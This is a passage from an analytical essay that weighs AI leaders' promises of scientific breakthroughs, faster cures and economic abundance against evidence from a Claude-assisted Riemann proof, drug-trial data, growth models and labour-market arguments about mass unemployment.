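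Amodei thinks more intelligence would greatly speed up biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing, better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody expected much of, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei argues, millions of AIs could pursue them at the same time and speed them up at least tenfold. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the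 results of others.

This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on success stories. We don't know how many small, unpromising projects by brilliant people went nowhere. The CRISPR delay is also ambiguous, because biologists probably lacked data as well as ideas for some of those 25 years. Researchers worked out in 2005 that the odd sequences in bacteria matched viral DNA, partly because databases of sequenced genomes had grown large enough to search.

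### Mathematics

A proof needs no laboratory, so mathematics is the easiest place to see whether AI can supply the thinking.

The strongest evidence that AI can make discoveries is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He developed it with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states that, under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming that Riemann was right, so a correct proof is immediately useful.

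Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks that a Lean proof has no missing steps. The kernel follows fixed logical rules, without the guesswork of a language model.

Volunteers had checked the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the process. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. This matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not prove the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers,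 written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which this verification does not cover.

Nobody fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis yet. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics that he had not mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" about the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution and has not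 decided whether to pay. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects the route to human understanding to be arduous.

This happened quickly. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had produced only a related result. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company did not expect the methods from that attempt to lead to a proof.

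In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Many people find the result credible, but it has not yet been formally recognized. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that OpenAI had taken the same route that he and Alpöge were already following with the help of AI tools. Others accused the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with those tools, which OpenAI strongly denies.

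Altman's forecast for 2026 was therefore right, at least in mathematics. AI systems can now supply thinking that had been scarce for over 160 years, although an expert still chose the problem and suggested an approach. Whether that thinking is cheap depends on the comparison, since millions of dollars would strain any mathematics department's budget but would not pay for one large drug trial.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check the results. Checking even this enormous proof took only a day. No program like the Lean kernel can verify a cancer drug, so somebody has to give it to patients and wait to see whether it works.

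### Biology and medicine

Anthropic also made the year's most publicised claim in biology. In September 2026 it said that Claude had found a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria, and Amodei suggested that this could be a new way to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report for the scientists. An experienced researcher might need weeks or months for the same analysis.

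The scientists don't know what the system does, and the work had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal when Scripps News reported on it in October. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, because they don't demonstrate gene editing. If the comparison with CRISPR is apt, Anthropic is where biologists were in the 1980s, when they had seen a strange pattern but had no use for it yet.

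The claim that Claude did this largely by itself is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He thinks that either the information somehow got into Claude's training or, more plausibly, Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the company's phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but on either explanation the episode is decent evidence that AI speeds up searching and much weaker evidence that AI can decide alone what is worth finding.

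Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 target molecules with little human help after the first prompt. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen molecule, and designing one can be an early step towards a drug. More than 20% of the designs worked, and the success rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic published the results itself, though two outside laboratories did the testing. Most of the targets are standard ones that researchers have studied for years, so a less familiar target might well be harder.

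Binders are still a long way from being medicines. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. In November 2025, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Tech Brew (2025) that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only entering early trials and that it was too early to judge them.

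Rentosertib is one of the few AI-designed drugs with published trial results. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. The phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, gave the drug or a placebo to 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

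Other candidates have failed. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, used it to pick an existing compound as a treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped the drug in 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm early hints of a benefit.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the clinical trial outcomes of AI-discovered molecules across the industry. The molecules had passed phase 1 80–90% of the time, well above the usual rate, but had passed phase 2 only about 40% of the time, roughly the usual rate. The phase 2 sample was very small. If the pattern holds, AI has so far helped chemists make molecules that are safer and behave better in the body, but has not made anyone much better at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

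### How much faster could a cure arrive?

Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew that even a brilliant design tool leaves "90 steps" between a new drug and the market. A simple formula shows how much those steps matter. Suppose a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

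Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. For example, if a drug programme takes 4 years for discovery and 8 years for animal tests, human trials and approval, *p* is 1/3. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the speed-up is 1/(2/3 + 1/30), or about 1.43, and the programme still takes 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years. Halving those 8 years would save as much time as instant discovery, without any improvement in discovery itself.

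The formula applies to a single drug and puts no limit on how many drugs researchers develop at once. Amodei's prediction depends on doing a great deal in parallel. A thousand programmes that started tomorrow could produce a large number of treatments in 2035. But at 8.4 years each, a ten-year window has room for only one round, so the cures would have to work at the first attempt. Amodei assumes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several attempts, and his dates for curing most diseases depend on that assumption.

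In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will be so rapid. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to adopt the products, and they think the later stages determine the speed of change. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes can kill, caution slows adoption further, often rightly. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

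The history of drug development gives reason to doubt that AGI would speed up the discovery of cures. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. DNA sequencing and chemical screening became far faster and cheaper during those decades, but speeding up these early steps did not speed up the whole process. A defender of AGI can answer that the industry got better at producing candidate drugs but not at choosing among them, and that AGI would supply the judgement needed to choose well.

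AI could also shorten the trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, and Amodei points out that the mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months.

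Those vaccines could be tested faster than most drugs because the virus was spreading so quickly. Pfizer's trial, with over 43,000 volunteers, recorded 170 infections within months, nearly all in the placebo group. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to last until participants would have developed the disease without it. Even a highly effective drug has to be checked for rare side effects, and a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

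Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring a biomarker, a sign in the body that stands in for the outcome they care about. Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing missing from research on longer lives. But biomarkers can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would save lives. A large trial later found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

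Preventing failures may be the more promising way for AI to help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If better models of human biology reduced that to seven in ten, the same trials would produce three times as many medicines, even if no trial became shorter. The phase 2 results so far show no such improvement, but the drugs tested came from much weaker AI than the systems of late 2026.

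Laboratory work poses a similar problem at an earlier stage. In the article that Scripps News carried, Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says that robots aren't close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Until they are, every additional AI biologist will need people to do those tasks.

The number of good drug candidates seems likely to increase greatly by the early 2030s. Some real cures seem likely too, especially for diseases where the effect shows up quickly. Curing *most* major diseases by 2036 seems unlikely, because many of them are slow chronic illnesses, for which nobody has yet shown how to cut eight years to one.

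### Problems of knowledge and problems of politics

Some problems persist because nobody knows the answer. Alzheimer's is one of these, and discovering a safe way to prevent it would remove most of the difficulty. Other problems persist even though a solution is known, because people disagree about who should pay for it or their institutions can't deliver it. Tuberculosis has been curable with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet it killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. A better antibiotic would help with resistant strains, but many of those people died because they weren't diagnosed or lacked a steady supply of existing pills.

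Amodei largely accepts this distinction. He is more confident that AI can invent treatments than that it can end poverty, because economies involve so many human constraints, including corruption and weak institutions. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Precedents include the elimination of smallpox through vaccination campaigns and the near-elimination of guinea worm disease.

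New knowledge can also make a political problem smaller. A malaria vaccine needed only once would be far easier to distribute than drugs taken after every infection. Amodei also mentions gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. A few releases of insects would then replace millions of treatments, though neighbouring countries would have to agree first.

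Climate change is both kinds of problem. Making clean energy and carbon removal cheaper is a problem of knowledge, and Amodei expects AI research to lower the costs enough to answer many of the objections to climate policy. He is probably right that people argue less about cheap solutions. But governments would still have to issue building permits for new energy sources, including Hassabis's, and decide where to put the plants and power lines and what to do for the regions that live off coal and oil.

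## The hope of abundance

The leaders of these companies also promise that cheap machine labour will make nearly everything plentiful, including medicine. Economists' estimates of the effect range from a gain too small to notice to a world economy that doubles every two or three years.

### What the companies mean by abundance

In *Our principles*, Altman calls the goal "universal prosperity", a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. He thinks this will take huge amounts of AI infrastructure and much lower costs, and says this is why OpenAI buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small. Amodei expects AI to greatly accelerate growth and create "a world of abundance". Demis Hassabis talks about "radical abundance", meaning an end to scarcity. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world where robots do the work and jobs are optional.

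These promises are about everyone, so a rise in average income alone would not fulfil them. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each, and one of them gets an extra $1 million. The average triples to $150,000, but nine of the ten are no better off. Who benefits depends on wages, ownership and taxes, and OpenAI (2026) mentions public wealth funds in its policy agenda. Some things, such as flats overlooking Central Park, also stay scarce however much machines produce.

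Surveys suggest that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year raises it about as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. If so, abundance would help the poorest people most, and a rich country could double its output without its citizens feeling much happier. The calculations below cover only output, not wellbeing.

### Why replacing labour could speed up growth

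Economists usually explain output by labour, capital (machines, buildings and computers) and know-how. A society can add capital, but not workers, by saving part of what it produces, and a bakery that keeps buying ovens without hiring anyone soon has idle ovens. Know-how can keep growing, but people have to discover it, and new ideas have become harder to find. So in many models, the number of people limits growth in the long run.

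A machine that could do a worker's job would remove this limit. Society could then use its output to buy more workers as well as more ovens, and the larger workforce would produce more. Something similar may have happened for much of history, when more food allowed more people to survive and more people had more ideas. This cycle ended around 1900, when birth rates fell in the richer countries.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out how strong the new loop would have to be. If AI also does research, growth keeps accelerating whenever

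β + *r* > 1

Here β measures how output responds to more workers and capital with the same know-how. It equals 1 if a second identical factory doubles output. The other term, *r*, measures how know-how responds to more research. American data on how quickly ideas get harder to find suggest that *r* is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. That isn't demanding, but the argument assumes that AI can replace people across the economy.

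### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024, asked how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that the gain in productivity is about equal to the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. His calculation goes like this:

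1. AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of the economy. This figure comes from a 2023 study that rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, according to a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, the average from early experiments with writers and customer-service staff. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is 14.4%.
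4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then lowers this to a little over half a percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn. GDP would rise more, by around 1%, because companies would also invest.

The 27% is the most outdated of these inputs, because it comes from models that could draft an email or suggest a reply to a customer. Software developers who use the agents of 2025 and 2026 record 2.8 times as many code changes as before, which would mean about 64% less effort per change. The 20% is probably too low as well, since the people who produced it were rating chatbots, before agents could operate a computer for hours. It's harder to say whether 2026 systems have made the 23% outdated, because that figure depends on what companies find worth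 doing as well as on what the technology can do.

Suppose instead that AI affects 40% of tasks, that half of these are profitable to automate, and that AI halves their labour cost. The gain is then about 5.3% over ten years, or half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also questioned Acemoglu's inputs, got 0.7 points a year in 2024. That would be a big improvement for a rich country, where productivity typically grows by 1–2% a year.

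But we can't use this formula to test the companies' larger claims. Even if AI did every task in the economy for free, multiplying 100% by 100% would only double output, which is about 7% growth a year over a decade. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, which is partly why its estimates are small.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI made research only somewhat more dependent on computing power. Acemoglu left out scientific breakthroughs because he didn't expect them to matter much within ten years. That expectation looks less safe after this year's results in mathematics, although a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself raise GDP.

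### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were researchers at Epoch AI when they wrote their review and have since founded a start-up that aims to automate work. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30% higher than in any previous year. This excludes recoveries from a crash. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

Their simplest calculation leaves out new ideas altogether. It assumes that an AI system can do whatever an average American worker does, and that society spends a fraction *s* of its output on AI workers and other capital. If labour accounts for 70% of output, growth exceeds 30% a year when

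*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *c* is the cost of the computing power for one AI worker. To estimate *c*, they assume that AI software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that much computing power cost around $15,000. The condition is then met if society saves 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

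A machine that cost $15,000 and did the work of someone who produces over $100,000 a year would pay for itself within a couple of months, and its owner could then buy another.

However, the result depends heavily on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also within the plausible range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produces. If chip prices keep halving every two and a half years, the decline would cancel out that tenfold difference in about eight years. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40%, which is high even by East Asian standards.

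They also acknowledge that the calculation leaves out robots and ignores how all this demand would affect chip prices. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the number of people in the American workforce.

More workers also don't automatically make anyone richer. If a country's population and output both double, each person has as much as before. AI workers wouldn't consume what they produce, so people would get it all, but someone has to want ten times as much of what the economy already makes. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would absorb an enormous increase in output without any new technology. This seems right for housing and travel, but less so for staple foods such as bread.

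Regulation could also slow things down, but they think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. They point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out anyway. This example shows that it's hard to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a city refuses planning permission for a power station or a medical board insists on a human doctor.

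They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. That is a bold forecast for economists, but much more cautious than promising abundance in the 2030s.

### Weak links

The case for explosive growth assumes that AI can replace workers in every task. Much of the disagreement is about what happens if it can replace them in most tasks but not all. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2019 that the remaining tasks can hold back the whole economy, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

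The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. Take a software company with two equally important tasks, writing code and checking it, and an elasticity of one half. If *a* is the amount of writing and *b* the amount of checking, its output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

At first *a* and *b* both equal 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the company ten times as productive at writing code, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes writing code unlimited, 1/*a* falls to zero, but output only doubles to 2 because the company can't check code any faster than before.

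But the people who used to write code could start checking it. If they all switch and are just as good at checking, *b* rises to 2 and output to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this movement in another calculation, which helps explain why their numbers are so large. With an elasticity of one half and people still needed for 10% of tasks, they get a hundredfold increase in output, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a programmer can learn to review code in a week but can't become a nurse that quickly.

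Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, apply the same logic to the American economy. If AI makes some set of tasks unlimited and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is now the share of GDP spent on those tasks and σ is the elasticity. The table shows the resulting increase in GDP.

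| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | All work at a computer (about a third) | Half of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, every entry would be infinite. So the results depend heavily on the elasticity, which is difficult to measure. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.4 to almost 0.9, while Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 between tasks.

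The history of American farming gives some support to the low estimates. Farmers became vastly more productive over the last two centuries, but people only wanted so much food. Its price fell, and farming shrank to about 1% of GDP, so another huge rise in farm productivity would now add little to GDP.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including research. If the future resembles the past, growth accelerates very slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then.

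These simulations rest on a shaky measurement. The economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how much work machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

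*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. But people who accept the weak-links model can still disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice as fast as the quickest scenario it found in the paper, because automation may come sooner than the economists assume. This objection is fair, because calibrating a model to the past makes sense if AGI continues past trends, and people disagree about whether it will.

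Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines can handle the vast majority of the weak links. He still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### What the data show so far

Software is a good place to look for weak links because developers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

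With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 2.8 times as many changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many finished versions. The gains shrink at each stage, as one would expect if people still have to review and release the code. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, even lower than Jones and Tonetti assume.

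The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The same may be happening with books. The researchers cite a study that found new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

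The 30% figure for releases may be too low. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because these can't release software directly. The study also misses software that companies write for their own use, where better code may be worth more than another app. The figure could also be too high, because developers who choose to adopt AI may have been about to get busier anyway, though the researchers tried to rule this out. Even if the 30% is right and lasts, it would add only about 0.6% to GDP, because software is a small part of the economy.

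Surveys of companies give similar results. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all, and most of those attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. Profit is an imperfect measure of abundance, though. If every law firm uses AI to write contracts faster, competition may force them all to cut their fees. Clients would then get cheaper contracts while the firms' profits stayed the same.

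The national figures are harder to interpret. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter. Quarterly rates vary widely, so one high figure doesn't establish a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an even higher rate of 4.9% for a single quarter a year earlier, when growth over the full year was only 1.9%. The latest full-year figure is 2.1%.

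Over a longer period, productivity growth does seem to have improved, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. But ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, and the pandemic changed how and where people worked. Growth since then doesn't fit an AI boom very well either. According to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), revised figures show growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so it slowed while AI got much better. It might have slowed more without AI, but the national accounts can't show that.

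### What would have to be automated

AI could plausibly add between half a percentage point and one percentage point to annual economic growth over the next decade. That would require AI to keep improving at office work and companies to reorganise around it, but most workers could stay where they are.

Making people several times richer would take much more. According to the table, unlimited work at a computer would raise GDP by at most 50% unless the elasticity is above one half or displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Even computer work is far from automated, since the best agent so far completes about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Robots would also have to do much of the construction, repair, transport and care work.

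Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if machines can eventually do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks, but people always have to do the other 5%. Those might include wiring a renovated house, running a kindergarten class or caring for someone with dementia at night. Output becomes 3.6 times as high with their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, or 20 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Many people would call a society 20 times as rich abundant, even if it now grew slowly.

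Sustained growth of 30% a year requires machines that produce more machines. AI would have to take over chip factories, mines, power stations and construction as well as research, with few steps that still need a person. If electricians still have to wire every data centre by hand, the AI workforce can't grow much faster than the supply of electricians.

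## Mass unemployment: the argument

An economy that could run without most of its workers might be very rich, but it isn't obvious how those workers would get a share of the wealth. People usually call this fear mass unemployment, but the phrase covers at least five different outcomes, and economic theory predicts some of them much more firmly than others.

### Five kinds of loss

Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that a person was paid to do. It doesn't necessarily put anyone out of work. A bookkeeper whose software now sorts the receipts may spend the time chasing late payments instead.

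Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. Those who give up looking are no longer counted in the labour force or the unemployment rate. In a town where 95 people work and 5 are looking for work, the rate is 5%. If ten workers lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate rises only to 5.6% (5 out of 90), although more than a tenth of the jobs have gone.

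Wages can also fall while everybody stays employed, as when a translator is paid half her old rate to correct machine drafts. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, can fall even while wages rise. If output rises from 100 to 200 and total pay from 60 to 70, workers are better off, but their share drops from 60% to 35%.

### What the companies have warned of

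In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he complained that some people had overlooked the time range, which runs until 2030, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

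Amodei's tone has varied since. Fortune (2026) reports that he sounded more relaxed in May, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that significant and lasting job loss was a "decent possibility" and might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two statements are compatible, although Fortune presents them as a retreat followed by a new escalation. His January essay had already described 90% automation as a stage that is good for workers but ends when machines can also do the last 10%.

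Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), published in the same month, warns that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, retraining and better job matching may fail to restore full employment. The company's economists see little effect on American jobs so far, as the next section describes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is vaguer. It says that incremental policy changes won't be enough on the way to superintelligence, but it doesn't say how many jobs might be lost.

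### The argument and the standard reply

The fear rests on an argument like this:

1. AGI, together with robots, will be able to do nearly every task that people now do for pay.
2. It will do these tasks for less than a person needs to live on.
3. Employers will be free to use it, and customers will accept the results.
4. AGI will also be able to do any new kinds of work that appear.
5. So most people will be unable to support themselves by working.

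A weaker version of the argument drops the fourth premise and relies on the speed of change. In this version, new work for people does appear, but too late to help someone like a 50-year-old accountant.

Economists have heard similar arguments about looms, tractors and computers. Their standard reply is that the argument rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. Amodei accepts this reply for earlier technologies. He points out that about 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few per cent do now. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, then threshing machines took over parts of the job, and eventually combine harvesters did nearly all of it. The farmers' descendants went to work in factories and later in offices.

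Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this reply into a formal model in 2018. They treat production as a list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. When machines take over more tasks, people have fewer left to do, which pushes wages down. But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. If the machine is far cheaper than the worker, wages can rise overall. If it is only slightly cheaper, as with many supermarket self-checkouts, workers lose tasks and hardly anybody gains.

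On its own, automation would still shrink labour's share of income over time, because machines take over more and more tasks. In the model, new tasks that people do better than machines can offset this, and such tasks have been common in practice. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

### Whether the reply survives AGI

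*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that the new-tasks argument depends on how finely we divide up work. "Prompt engineer" was a new job in 2023, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. On this view, a new job is a new combination of old tasks, so a machine that can do all of those tasks can do the job as soon as somebody invents it.

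Amodei makes much the same point when he calls AI a general substitute for human labour. A graduate who can't find work in finance can usually try law or consulting, which need similar abilities. If AI disrupts all three at once, she loses those alternatives, and AI will probably also be good at any new jobs that replace them.

He gives three further reasons why this time may be different. One is speed. In two years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing all the code for some engineers. He says this pace implies a painful transition but doesn't show that the labour market will never recover. He also thinks AI is matching people of lower intellectual ability first and moving upward, so it could shut them out of work in a way that retraining can't fix. It is too early to tell whether he is right, though in one early experiment the least experienced customer-service staff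 gained most from an AI assistant.

His last reason is that AI developers deliberately look for gaps in a model's skills and train the next model to fill them, whereas people kept doing the work that a weaving machine couldn't. This is true of many gaps, but others, such as models' inability to retain what they learn from one day to the next, have lasted longer and can keep many people employed.

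The breadth of AI is the most serious of these reasons because it directly undermines the new-tasks argument. But it shows only that a machine could do the new work, and whether anyone would use one depends on the price.

### What an hour of work is worth

A person can be worse than a machine at everything and still have paid work, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system running on one rack of chips can draft 100 contracts or answer 200 customer letters, while a clerk can draft one contract or answer five letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the machine could draft half a contract, but the clerk could draft only a fifth of one. If the clerk answers five letters that the machine would otherwise have answered, the machine has time to draft another two and a half contracts.

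The clerk's pay depends on the price of the machine's time. Five letters, an hour's work for him, take the machine 90 seconds. If chips are scarce and the machine rents for $800 an hour, those 90 seconds cost $20, so an employer would pay the clerk up to $20 an hour. If chipmakers then expand production and the rent falls to $80 an hour, the same 90 seconds cost $2. The clerk is as good at his job as before, but his wage can't stay above $2 an hour for long.

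A price like that is plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, as described in the previous section, that $15,000 of hardware could run one AI worker. If the hardware lasted three years and ran day and night, it would cost about 57 cents an hour, plus electricity. If the brain does ten times as many operations as they assumed, the hardware would cost about $5.70 an hour.

So comparative advantage gives the clerk something to do but doesn't guarantee him a living. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after the tractor arrived, but the work no longer paid for their feed. Amodei adds that the argument ignores the cost of dealing with people. If checking the clerk's letters takes $3 of computing an hour, he isn't worth hiring even for free.

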